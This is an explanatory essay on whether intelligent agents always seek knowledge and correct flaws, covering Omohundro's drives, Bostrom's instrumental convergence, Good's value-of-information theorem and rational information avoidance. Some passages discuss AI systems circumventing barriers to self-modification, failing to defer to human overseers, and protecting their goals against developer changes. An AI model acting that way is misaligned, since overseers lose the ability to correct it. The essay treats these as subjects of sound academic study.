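# Whether a sufficiently intelligent agent will always try to improve its knowledge and correct its known flaws

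## The claim and the argument for it

A recurring claim in writing about advanced artificial intelligence is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to improve its knowledge and correct the faults it finds in its own beliefs and reasoning. An agent here is any system that chooses actions based on the results it expects, so a person, a company or a computer program can be one. The argument is that an agent will usually achieve its goals better if it understands its situation accurately, which gives it a reason to improve that understanding.

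Suppose a program runs a gearbox factory, and its final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake, is to deliver as many gearboxes as possible this year. By noon on Monday it must hire lorries for the week, but two of its own forecasts contradict each other. The forecast based on machine hours is 1,000 gearboxes, and the one based on the parts that suppliers have promised is 800. The right number of lorries depends on which forecast is correct, so the program has an instrumental reason to look into the discrepancy, meaning a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a final goal. The program doesn't need to value consistency for its own sake to have this reason. If lorries were free and nothing else depended on the forecasts, it could keep both on file for years and lose nothing.

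The program's world model is everything it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Its credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. Early on Monday, its credence that a parts shortage will hold output down to 800 is 50%. This is its prior, the credence it holds before seeing the evidence in question. Then the line stops because it has run out of bearings. Suppose that such a stop happens on 60% of Mondays when parts are short and on 10% of other Mondays. The program revises its credence by Bayesian updating. It multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so its credence in a shortage rises to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

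The new credence changes what the program should do. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose value is measured in gearboxes delivered, and a fleet large enough for 1,000 gearboxes wastes money worth 60 gearboxes if the line produces only 800. Before the stoppage, the large fleet had an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 740 = 870, while the small fleet was certain to yield 800. After the stoppage, the large fleet's expected utility is about 777, so the small fleet is the better choice. In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before it chooses.

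The clash between the forecasts is a known flaw, meaning a fault in the program's beliefs or reasoning that the program itself recognises. An anomaly is an observation that the world model made very improbable or cannot account for, such as a day when output fell by a third although every machine ran and every parts bin was full. The program can also be wrong when its forecasts don't clash. If thieves are taking finished gearboxes at night, and every hypothesis the program considers is about machines or parts, it has a misspecified model, a set of hypotheses that does not include the true one. Updating only shifts credence among the hypotheses in the set, so it will never lead the program to conclude that thieves are responsible.

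### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim about machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will tend towards what economists call rational behaviour.

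In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that self-improvement is valuable because its benefits last. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, performs better from then on. Settling Monday's forecast gains the factory program one well-chosen fleet, while repairing the routine that produces the forecasts helps it every Monday. But mistakes last just as long. A bad change might stop the system from working, or corrupt its record of its own goals so that its later self worked against its current goals. Omohundro therefore expected nearly all such systems to seek self-knowledge along with self-improvement, because they would need to understand a modification before risking it.

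The case for rationality starts from a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in economics. In Omohundro's account, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, with credences that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it can be exploited into losing resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles until the money runs out. Competitors and natural selection work against this kind of irrationality only where somebody is already exploiting it. A system that can examine its own structure could look for every such weakness in advance, and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition is a significant concession, because it makes the drive depend on how many resources the repairs would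 use.

How strongly the threat of exploitation pushes an agent toward consistency is disputed. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the argument from guaranteed losses and calls it surprisingly simple. Designers also push agents toward consistency. Self-Aware Systems' *autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) gives the example of a missile-defence controller deciding which incoming missiles to target. Because lives are at stake, its builders will want its choices to be consistent, whatever reasons the controller itself may have. So even if most future machines reasoned consistently, that would not by itself confirm the claim, which is about what agents have reason to do for themselves.

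In *The Future of Computing*, an article on the site of Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro called the drives economic, meaning that a system does not have to obey them but is worse off if it doesn't. He did not mean that the system feels an urge. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, uses air travel as an example. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and nobody concludes that travellers have a separate drive to buy tickets. In the same way, an agent needs no special component for seeking knowledge, and it will leave a fact alone when learning it would not serve its goal. People do have such a component, curiosity, but a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would work out the value of the information instead.

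It is also unclear how often the exception "unless explicitly counteracted" applies. In his talk, Omohundro thought it hopeless to keep such systems from improving themselves, because a system will treat any barrier to a modification that serves its goal as a problem to solve. He said even a built-in revulsion against altering itself would fail, since the system might build a proxy to do the work. Yet in the later article he recommended that early systems have a value that requires human approval for proposed changes. His argument in the talk implies that the exception hardly ever applies, but his later recommendation would work only if engineers can create one deliberately.

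### Bostrom on cognitive enhancement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) adopted the underlying idea but was more careful about its scope. He also disliked the word "drive", which people don't normally use for instrumental goals such as filing a tax return. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent agent may therefore want only to calculate more decimals of pi. An argument about what such agents do can't assume that they value truth for its own sake, so it has to show that knowledge would help them achieve their other goals.

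Cognitive enhancement is one of Bostrom's convergent goals, alongside self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better technology and more resources. Greater rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. For similar reasons, agents will tend to value "many kinds of information", though not all kinds, and most of Bostrom's discussion concerns the exceptions.

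An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge. An agent may also prefer to know less when knowledge takes time, effort, storage or processing. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it has less use for. Some agents may have final goals that include not knowing certain things. Others may benefit from ignorance because of how it looks to those they deal with, or because it helps them keep a commitment. Incoherent credences may also do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them.

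At the other end, he described an agent for which enhancement has very high instrumental value, because its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so to shape the future as it prefers. It would be a mistake to infer the general claim from this case, since a program that has to deliver a year's supply of gearboxes, for example, is not in that situation.

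In each of Bostrom's exceptions, the agent that declines to learn is right to decline, given what it wants. The exceptions do not cover an agent that would gain a great deal from learning something but does not know there is anything to learn.

### Three strengths of the claim

Omohundro and Bostrom defend slightly different versions of the claim, and much confusion comes from mistaking one version for another. The universal claim is that every intelligent agent always seeks better knowledge. The default claim is that an intelligent agent does so unless something outweighs or blocks it. The net-benefit claim is that it does so whenever it expects the benefits of the improvement to outweigh the drawbacks.

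Omohundro came close to the universal claim in a talk that his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), put online. He said that "any system which acts in a rational way will want to self-improve itself" and that his discussion therefore applied to all AIs. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that form. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and Bostrom remarked that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The space of possible minds is so large that any statement about all of them has many chances to be false (Arbital). The factory program is a more ordinary counterexample, because it has no reason to count the bricks in its walls.

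The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" expresses the default claim, and Arbital defines convergence the same way. A kind of strategy is convergent in this sense if, for at least 90% of a large class of simply describable goals, the best plan the agent can find seems likely to be of that kind. The entry calls the 90% arbitrary, and nobody has measured the proportion for seeking knowledge. The default claim becomes empty if anything can count as outweighing or blocking the pursuit of knowledge, because every agent that neglects its knowledge can then be classed as an exception. The claim has content only to the extent that its defender can list the exceptions beforehand and say how common they are.

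Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh make roughly this complaint in *AI prediction case study 5*. They split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They regarded it as nearly certain that a generic AI could develop the drives, but thought the claim that it very likely would needs further assumptions. They used humans as a test case. People are fairly intelligent, but many make no effort to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who held that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan, and some give up cognitive ability for other pleasures.

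One reader replied beneath the post that this last case is not a counterexample, because an agent should trade an instrumental good for something it values in itself. Spending wages on a trip to Tahiti likewise doesn't refute the idea that people work to buy things they want. Another reader pointed out that people learn slowly and have short working lives, limits that hardly any AI would face. Both replies seem right, but they defend only the claim that an agent will seek knowledge when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and don't show that its drive to know more will usually outweigh its other motives.

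The cost-benefit claim is the easiest of the three to defend, because it comes close to describing how an expected-utility agent chooses. It is also the weakest, because it concerns only what the agent expects. It holds even for an agent that stops learning because of a mistaken estimate, and it does not imply that the agent will end up knowing much.

### Two senses of "intelligent"

"Intelligent" can mean skilled at achieving goals, or it can mean having a broad understanding. Most of the technical literature uses the first sense. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized the common features of the definitions they had gathered as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Bostrom similarly defines intelligence as skill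 at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

Definitions in this family differ over whether resource limits matter, which bears on the cost-benefit claim. Omohundro defined intelligence on the Self-Aware Systems site as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources", because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) calls the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" and counts only how well an agent performs across many environments. On Omohundro's definition, an agent that uses a week of computing on a forecast worth only an hour of it is to that extent less intelligent, so avoiding waste is part of being intelligent. On Legg and Hutter's, waste matters only if the agent achieves less because of it.

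If intelligence means skill, understanding is a means to success. Legg and Hutter treat the abilities to learn, adapt and understand as implicit in their definition of intelligence, because these abilities enable an agent to succeed in many environments. A generally skilled agent therefore has some disposition to learn, since nobody could give it the facts of every environment in advance. How much it learns, and about what, depends on what it needs to succeed.

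In comments collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), the philosopher David Pearce argues that understanding can involve far more than modelling and prediction. To understand a bat's mind, he says, one has to know what echolocation is like for the bat. He contrasts a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which understands what other subjects experience, with a "narrow" one that might turn people into paperclips without any insight into what this means for them.

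Pearce's sense of "intelligent" is legitimate, but it risks making the claim true by definition. If an agent counts as intelligent only when it understands widely and examines its own assumptions, then an agent that leaves large gaps alone is not intelligent, whatever its skills. The claim that intelligent agents seek to fill their gaps would then not help predict what a machine with great skill and narrow interests will do. On the skill sense, the claim could be false, so it needs an argument.

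### The argument in five premises

With "intelligent" meaning skill at achieving goals, the argument for a given agent and a given gap or flaw runs as follows.

1. How well the agent achieves its final goal depends on facts, including facts about itself.
2. A better world model leads, in expectation, to choices that serve the goal better.
3. The agent recognises the gap in its world model, or the flaw in its reasoning.
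4. The agent can close the gap or repair the flaw.
5. The improvement is worth its cost.

If all five premises hold, the agent has sufficient instrumental reason to make the improvement, and an agent skilled enough at pursuing its goals will act on it. The premises concern one gap at a time, so they directly support the cost-benefit claim. The default claim also requires that the premises usually hold together, and the universal claim requires that they hold for every agent and every gap.

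The first premise is hard to deny in general, but one can easily reject it for particular facts. The dispute over whether a superintelligence would come to understand consciousness or morality is largely about whether its success would depend on understanding them.

The second premise claims only that knowledge helps in expectation. Suppose the factory program sees the stoppage and hires the small fleet, but then a forgotten crate of bearings turns up and the line makes 1,000 gearboxes after all. The program would have done better not knowing about the stoppage, but the premise still holds because the program could not have counted on the crate. It is a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, though Bostrom notes that the models behind this result exclude agents that value ignorance for its own sake and agents whose minds others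 can read. Objections from strategic ignorance are directed at these assumptions.

The objection that an agent may wrongly believe nothing is missing challenges the third premise. The program with the thieves at its gate has every incentive to find them but does not look. Recognition also depends on the agent's own standards. Soares and Yudkowsky stress in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, that an AI fixes what it regards as a flaw. Bostrom claims only that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons.

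The fourth premise holds largely because of the kind of system Omohundro chose to discuss. In another talk, also published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and that can change every part of itself. An agent without those powers may know about its flaw and be unable to fix it. Another difficulty arises when the flaw is in the reasoning that the agent would use to make the repair.

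The objection that an agent may rationally stop before its knowledge is complete attacks the fifth premise, which is usually stated too weakly. An inquiry has to be better than every other use of the same time and resources, including uses that involve learning nothing, as well as being worth the time and resources it takes. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who can buy a plane ticket to San Francisco for $20,000 from one seller or $400 from another. The expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but it is still the wrong purchase. Similarly, suppose the factory program can spend Monday morning either tracing the error in its forecasts or getting more bearings from the supplier. If getting the bearings would put more gearboxes on the lorries, the program should do that and leave the contradiction unresolved.

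## What information is worth to an agent with a goal

The premise that a better world model leads, in expectation, to better choices has a mathematical basis. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. But often it doesn't expect to do better either, and the proof relies on conditions that real agents don't always meet.

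### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one action from a fixed list. It can choose now, or it can first make an observation, without giving anything up to do so, and then choose from the same list. If it chooses now, it takes the action with the highest expected utility by its present credences. If it looks first, it updates on what it finds and takes whichever action is then best. Because it doesn't yet know what it will find, the value of looking first is the average expected utility of the best action after each possible finding, weighted by the agent's present credence in that finding. Good's theorem is that this average is never below the expected utility of the best action chosen now.

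The proof is short. Write p(e) for the agent's credence that the finding will be e, EU(a) for the expected utility of action a today, and EU(a | e) for its expected utility after finding e. Today's expected utility of any given action is the average of the values it would have after the various findings:

EU(a) = Σ p(e) × EU(a | e), summed over all findings e.

Let a* be the action that is best today. After any finding, a* is still on the list, so the best action at that point is at least as good as a*:

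max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e), where max picks the best action a.

Now multiply both sides by p(e) and add up over all the findings. By the first equation, the right-hand side becomes EU(a*), the value of choosing now. The left-hand side becomes the value of looking first:

Σ p(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a*).

Informally, an agent that looks at the evidence can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal, and the evidence is worth nothing to the agent, when a* remains best, or tied for best, after every finding the agent thinks possible.

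The idea is older than Good's note. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Good assumed that the agent learns some statement for certain. Evidence can also change an agent's credences without making any statement certain, as when a glimpse of a bridge through fog raises its credence that the bridge is sound from 0.7 to 0.85. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to such evidence.

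Skyrms then reduced the requirement to a form of trust in the agent's future credences. If the agent supposes that it will come to have a credence of 0.85 in some claim, its current credence in that claim, under that supposition, must also be 0.85. The change in credence can have any cause, including the agent thinking harder about what it already knows. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that re-examines its own beliefs as well as to one that gathers new observations.

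### A bridge and three tests

Suppose an agent needs to cross a river. Taking the bridge has a utility of 100 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it is sound. Taking a detour has a utility of 60 either way. Without more information, taking the bridge has an expected utility of 70, so the agent takes the bridge.

If the agent could find out for certain whether the bridge is sound, it would cross a sound bridge and take the detour round an unsound one. Its expected utility would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, so perfect information is worth 18.

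A test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the bridge is sound, is worth less. A good result has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and raises the agent's credence that the bridge is sound to about 0.90, so the agent crosses. A bad result lowers the credence to about 0.37, so the agent takes the detour. The expected utility is 0.62 × 90.3 + 0.38 × 60 = 78.8, which makes the test worth 8.8.

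The 8.8 also follows from the cases in which the test changes the agent's choice. The test has a 0.24 probability of turning the agent away from an unsound bridge, which gains 60, and a 0.14 probability of turning it away from a sound one, which loses 40. The gains average 14.4 and the losses 5.6, a difference of 8.8. Taking the test is the right decision even though it has a 14% chance of leaving the agent worse off.

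A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here. Even after a bad result, the agent's credence that the bridge is sound is about 0.61, so crossing has an expected value of 60.9, which is still higher than the detour's 60. The result is evidence about whether the bridge is sound, but neither result would change what the agent does. A test that is right at least half the time has value only if its accuracy exceeds about 61%. Above that point, a test of accuracy q is worth 46q − 28.

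The value of evidence also depends on the agent's alternatives. If the detour paid only 20, the agent would cross even after a bad result from the 80% test, so that test would be worthless too. The agent's starting credence matters as well. Perfect information is worth most, 24, to an agent whose credence is 0.6, because crossing and the detour are then equally good. It is worth nothing to an agent that is already certain the bridge is sound, whether or not that certainty is justified, because the theorem compares options using the agent's own credences. An agent that is certain but wrong will therefore see no value in the evidence that would correct it.

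An agent also can't always value pieces of evidence one at a time. Suppose it can take two independent tests, each 60% accurate. Either test alone is worth nothing. But if both give bad results, the agent's credence that the bridge is sound falls to about 0.51, and the detour becomes the better choice. The pair is worth 2. An agent that rejected every observation useless by itself would reject both tests and lose that gain.

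### Truths that serve no goal

If evidence has value only because it might change a decision, much evidence has no value. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2003) used this point against the view that the rationality of beliefs is a kind of instrumental rationality. He argued that people don't generally have the goal of believing the truth, and that on many subjects they have no other goal that the truth would serve. But they still seem to have reason to believe what their evidence supports.

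*Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) discusses an example based on Kelly's. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and wants to watch it that evening without knowing how it ends. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it tells him that a character dies. Believing this seems to do nothing for Max's goals, yet most philosophers judge that he has a reason to believe it.

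Kelly concluded that the reason must come from somewhere other than Max's goals. That doesn't help predict what an intelligent agent will do, because the agent might not care about reasons that don't serve its goals. The objection therefore limits the argument from instrumental reasons. That argument gives an agent no reason to learn a truth that would serve none of its goals, now or later.

Willoughby replies that such truths are rarer than they look. He compares accuracy to health. People may not value health for its own sake, but it helps with a career, a marriage and a golf swing, so they have reason to look after it whatever their current goals. He calls this kind of goal "embedded". Accuracy is embedded too, partly because people can't tell which facts they will need. Hardly anyone cares what the state beverage of Delaware is, but it might be the million-dollar question on a quiz show.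 Someone who regularly ignores evidence about small things may also be unable to follow it when the stakes are high. Even Max has goals at stake, because a colleague whose word he refuses to believe will feel distrusted.

The bridge example can also show how much it is worth to have a fact that might become useful later. The 60% test is worth nothing while the detour is worth 60. If roadworks raise the detour's value to 65, a bad result makes the detour the better choice, and the same test is worth 1.9. An agent that sees a one in ten chance of facing that later choice, and can keep the result until then, should value the test at 0.19 today. That is enough to justify reading a result the agent already has, but perhaps not sending out an engineer to get one.

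This difference limits the reply. Willoughby is mainly concerned with believing what one's evidence already supports, which usually takes less effort than resisting it. Seeking new evidence takes effort, so the chance of using it later has to be large enough to justify the search. The argument about habit applies to people because carelessness in one area tends to spread to others. A program whose carelessness about drinks didn't affect its care about bridges would have less reason to be accurate about everything.

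Willoughby doesn't claim that accuracy is always useful. He accepts that an idealised Max whose only goal was to believe that the character survived would have no reason to believe his colleague, and he suggests that philosophers who judge otherwise are applying a good rule of thumb to a case it doesn't fit. His reply therefore supports the default claim for agents with many and changing goals, but gives it much less support for an agent with one narrow goal and a predictable future. The default claim is that an intelligent agent seeks knowledge unless something outweighs or blocks it.

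### What the proof takes for granted

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" if it means that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one. The proof needs several conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, and afterwards the agent has the same actions with the same payoffs.
- Looking doesn't change the thing the agent is looking at.
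- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.
- The agent has a single credence in each claim and ranks its actions by expected utility.
- The agent's choice is not itself evidence about the state of the world.
- Nobody behaves differently because of what the agent knows.
- The agent will have the same preferences when it acts as it has when it decides whether to look.

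The condition that looking is free excludes nearly every real inquiry, because inquiry takes time and resources that the agent could use for something else. It also excludes Max's case, because hearing about the ending deprives him of an evening's suspense.

Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film scene in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When asked if he is sure it's dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. A superintelligent agent might think of a different test, but it would have the same problem if the only test were to strike the match.

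### Agents that distrust their own updating

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain beforehand that it will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that a rational agent usually shouldn't be certain of this. A stroke can damage a person's reasoning, and psychologists have documented many ordinary errors, such as the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails because a fair coin has just landed heads. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction too, and plausibly so can any agent with a physical form.

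In one of his cases, Ann is deciding how to bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet. A small bet wins or loses 1, and a large bet wins 2 or loses 10. Before the first flip she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so no bet is worth more than declining. She may watch the first flip for free. If it lands heads, her credence in heads on the second flip should rise to 2/3, which makes the small bet on heads worth 1/3 and the large one worth −2. If it lands tails, the same values apply to bets on tails.

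But Ann suspects she might overreact, become more than 90% confident of a repeat, and take the large bet. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90%, but the two bets then tie at 0.8, so it must be slightly higher.) If she gives probability ε to overreacting, then by her present credences watching the flip is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative whenever ε is greater than 1/7. At ε = 0.2 it is about −0.13, so Ann should look away from evidence that is free, true and relevant, even if she would not in fact have overreacted.

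Neth proves that, for any agent even slightly unsure that it will update by Bayes' rule, some set of options gives it reason to refuse free evidence, provided that its errors don't happen to point towards the better action. The proof establishes only that such a set of options exists. If Ann's chance of overreacting were 1%, watching would be worth 0.31, nearly as much as it would be to an agent that fully trusted itself. A highly intelligent agent could still have this reason to refuse evidence, but if its errors are rare, the reason will be decisive only where the evidence is of little value or a mistake would be very harmful. The agent could also repair the reasoning it distrusts.

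Bias is a reason for an agent to avoid a source only if the agent distrusts its own ability to allow for the bias properly. Suppose an inspector approves every sound bridge, but also approves half of the unsound ones because the owner pays him. If the agent knows this, his approval raises its credence that the bridge is sound to about 0.82, and his refusal proves that the bridge is unsound. His reports are worth 9 to the agent at the bridge, slightly more than the unbiased test that is right 80% of the time. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives an example of such distrust. He prefers to grade papers without seeing the students' names because he might give too much weight to a student's good result last time.

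A manipulator can exploit the same weakness by choosing which true things to tell the agent. Intelligence gives less protection against this than against random error, since the manipulator may be just as intelligent. One proposal for keeping AI systems under human control relies on the system deferring to people because their decisions give it useful information. Neth points out that if the system isn't certain how it will react to that information, Good's theorem no longer guarantees that it will want to defer.

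### Agents that choose by other rules

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak defends a rule that lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes. In *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010), she showed that such an agent should sometimes refuse free evidence, because the risk of being misled outweighs the possible gain.

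In the bridge example, suppose the agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Crossing is now worth only 0.7² × 100 = 49, so the agent plans to take the detour for 60. Someone then offers it the test that is right 60% of the time. A good result would raise its credence that the bridge is sound to about 0.78, making crossing worth 60.5, just enough for the agent to cross. After a bad result it would take the detour.

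Before the test, this plan gives a 42% chance of 100, a 46% chance of 60 and a 12% chance of 0. By the agent's own rule, the plan is worth 0.88² × 60 + 0.42² × 40, or about 53.5. The agent can get 60 by taking the detour now, so it would give up as much as about 6.5 to avoid a free test. It could take the test safely if it could commit to the detour whatever the result, but then the test would be useless.

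Whether this behaviour is irrational is disputed. Neth reports that Buchak considers it a serious drawback of her theory, while some critics treat it as a reason to reject the theory. More intelligence would not necessarily change the behaviour, because the rule describes how much the agent minds risk, and an agent that calculates perfectly can still mind risk a great deal. If Omohundro is right that self-improving systems tend towards maximising expected utility, few advanced agents will follow such a rule. But his claim needs independent support, which Good's theorem can't provide because it assumes that agents maximise expected utility.

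A similar problem arises for an agent that has no single credence in some claims. Suppose a box contains either a red or a blue ball, and the agent has no idea how likely each colour is, so it has a set of credences in red that covers everything from 0 to 1. Someone has also tossed a fair coin out of sight. The agent can take either a bet that pays 100 on heads or 40 for certain. It ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set, so it prefers the bet, which is worth 50 on every credence.

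Now a friend who has seen both the coin and the ball offers to tell the agent either "heads with red, or tails with blue" or "heads with blue, or tails with red", whichever is true. After either message, the agent's credence in heads will equal its credence in red or in blue, so it will spread from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility of the bet will then be 0, and the agent will take the 40. It can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 10 to avoid hearing the message.

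Statisticians call this spreading "dilation". Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent that represents its uncertainty as a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), asked whether a theory of rational choice should ever let an agent pay to avoid free data. They wrote that if it shouldn't, the only acceptable theory they knew of was the Bayesian one with a single, mathematically well-behaved prior. Neth thinks this defense of the standard theory is weaker than it looks, because an agent that follows the theory but doubts its own updating can also have reason to avoid free data.

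Intelligence alone doesn't prevent dilation. A very capable agent might still have no good basis for choosing one credence over another on some questions. If it then adopted a set of credences and a cautious decision rule, it could end up refusing the friend's message. Other decision rules for sets of credences allow but don't require an agent to refuse free evidence in such cases.

Good's conclusion also fails for some agents that treat their own choices as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A tester has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and her predictions are usually right. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs them,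 so it recommends taking only the opaque box.

Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before the choice, and assumes that the tester predicts just as reliably for people who look. Once the evidential agent has looked, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because doing so then gets it an extra $1,000. The tester will probably have predicted this and left the opaque box empty. If her predictions are right 90% of the time, the agent can expect $900,000 if it doesn't look and $101,000 if it does, so it should refuse to look. An agent that ranks actions only by what they cause would take both boxes whether or not it looked, and loses nothing by looking. Which of these theories a rational agent should follow is still disputed, so a highly intelligent agent might follow either.

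### Rivals and later selves

All these cases involve an agent acting alone. When other people are involved, information can also harm an agent because they know or suspect that the agent has it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only on someone who receives it. An agent can therefore benefit from being out of reach, as long as the person making the threat knows that the agent can't be reached.

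The same thing happens in trade. Suppose a machine that works is worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to its owner, while a broken one is worth nothing to either. Neither has tested it, and both have a credence of 0.7 that it works. It is then worth 70 to the buyer and 56 to the owner, and they agree on a price of 63. If the owner secretly tests the machine before the sale, he can keep it if it works and sell it for 63 if it doesn't. His expected payoff is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 63 = 74.9 instead of 63, so the secret test is worth 11.9 to him.

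Now suppose the buyer knows that the owner has tested the machine, and the owner can't prove what he found. An owner with a working machine won't accept less than 80, but the buyer won't pay more than 70 for a machine that may be broken. Only an owner with a broken machine would sell at that price, so the buyer refuses and there is no sale. The owner's expected value is 56, which is 7 less than if he had never run the test.

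Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. If an agent is known for finding things out, buyers will assume it has inspected the machine even when it hasn't. It then has the disadvantage of seeming informed without having the information, so it might as well run the test unless it can convince them that it is ignorant.

An agent's later self can play a role like the rival's. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied people whose preferences change as the moment of choice approaches. Suppose a woman will decide tomorrow whether to smoke. The pleasure of smoking would add 30 to her well-being, but smoking might cause an illness years later that would subtract 100. Today she gives both their full weight, so she wants to smoke tomorrow only if the risk of illness is below 30%. Tomorrow she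 will give the illness only half its weight, so she will smoke if the risk is below 60%.

She currently puts the risk at 65%, so she expects to abstain. She could learn from a free medical report whether her risk is 50% or 80%, which she thinks are equally likely. If it is 80%, she will still abstain. If it is 50%, she will smoke, which she values today at 30 − 50 = −20. The report therefore has an expected value of −10 to her today, so she is better off not reading it.

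Omohundro and Bostrom both expected capable agents to protect their final goals from change. An agent that succeeded would not need to guard against its later self, but one that couldn't stop others from changing its goals would be in the woman's position. If it expected its developers to give it different goals next month, it could have a reason today to avoid learning things that its later self would use against its current goals.

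## Inconsistent beliefs and the reasons to repair them

An agent that finds a contradiction among its beliefs knows, without gathering new evidence, that at least one of them is false. It doesn't yet know which one, or whether the mistake will ever harm it. Philosophers have two main arguments that inconsistent credences are harmful, one about losing bets and one about losing accuracy.

### The betting argument

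Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. If it judges bets by their average return, it will pay up to $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for one that returns $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20, exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the agent would sell the two tickets for $0.80 and have to pay out $1, again losing $0.20. The loss in dollars is the difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences, so a small inconsistency leads to a small loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which credences of 0.51 and 0.51 lead to a sure loss of two cents on a one-dollar wager.

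A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the bettor money however things turn out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Its general form is that a bookmaker can sell an agent a Dutch book if and only if the agent's credences break the rules of probability. A related argument supports Bayesian updating. If a bookmaker knows that an agent will revise its credences by some other rule, the bookmaker can offer bets before and after the revision that together lose the agent money.

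Often no bookmaker is there to exploit an inconsistent agent. Bales points out that an exploiter would have to know about the inconsistency, want to profit from it and be able to offer the right trades. Someone who wanted the agent's money could also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and consistency does not protect against those.

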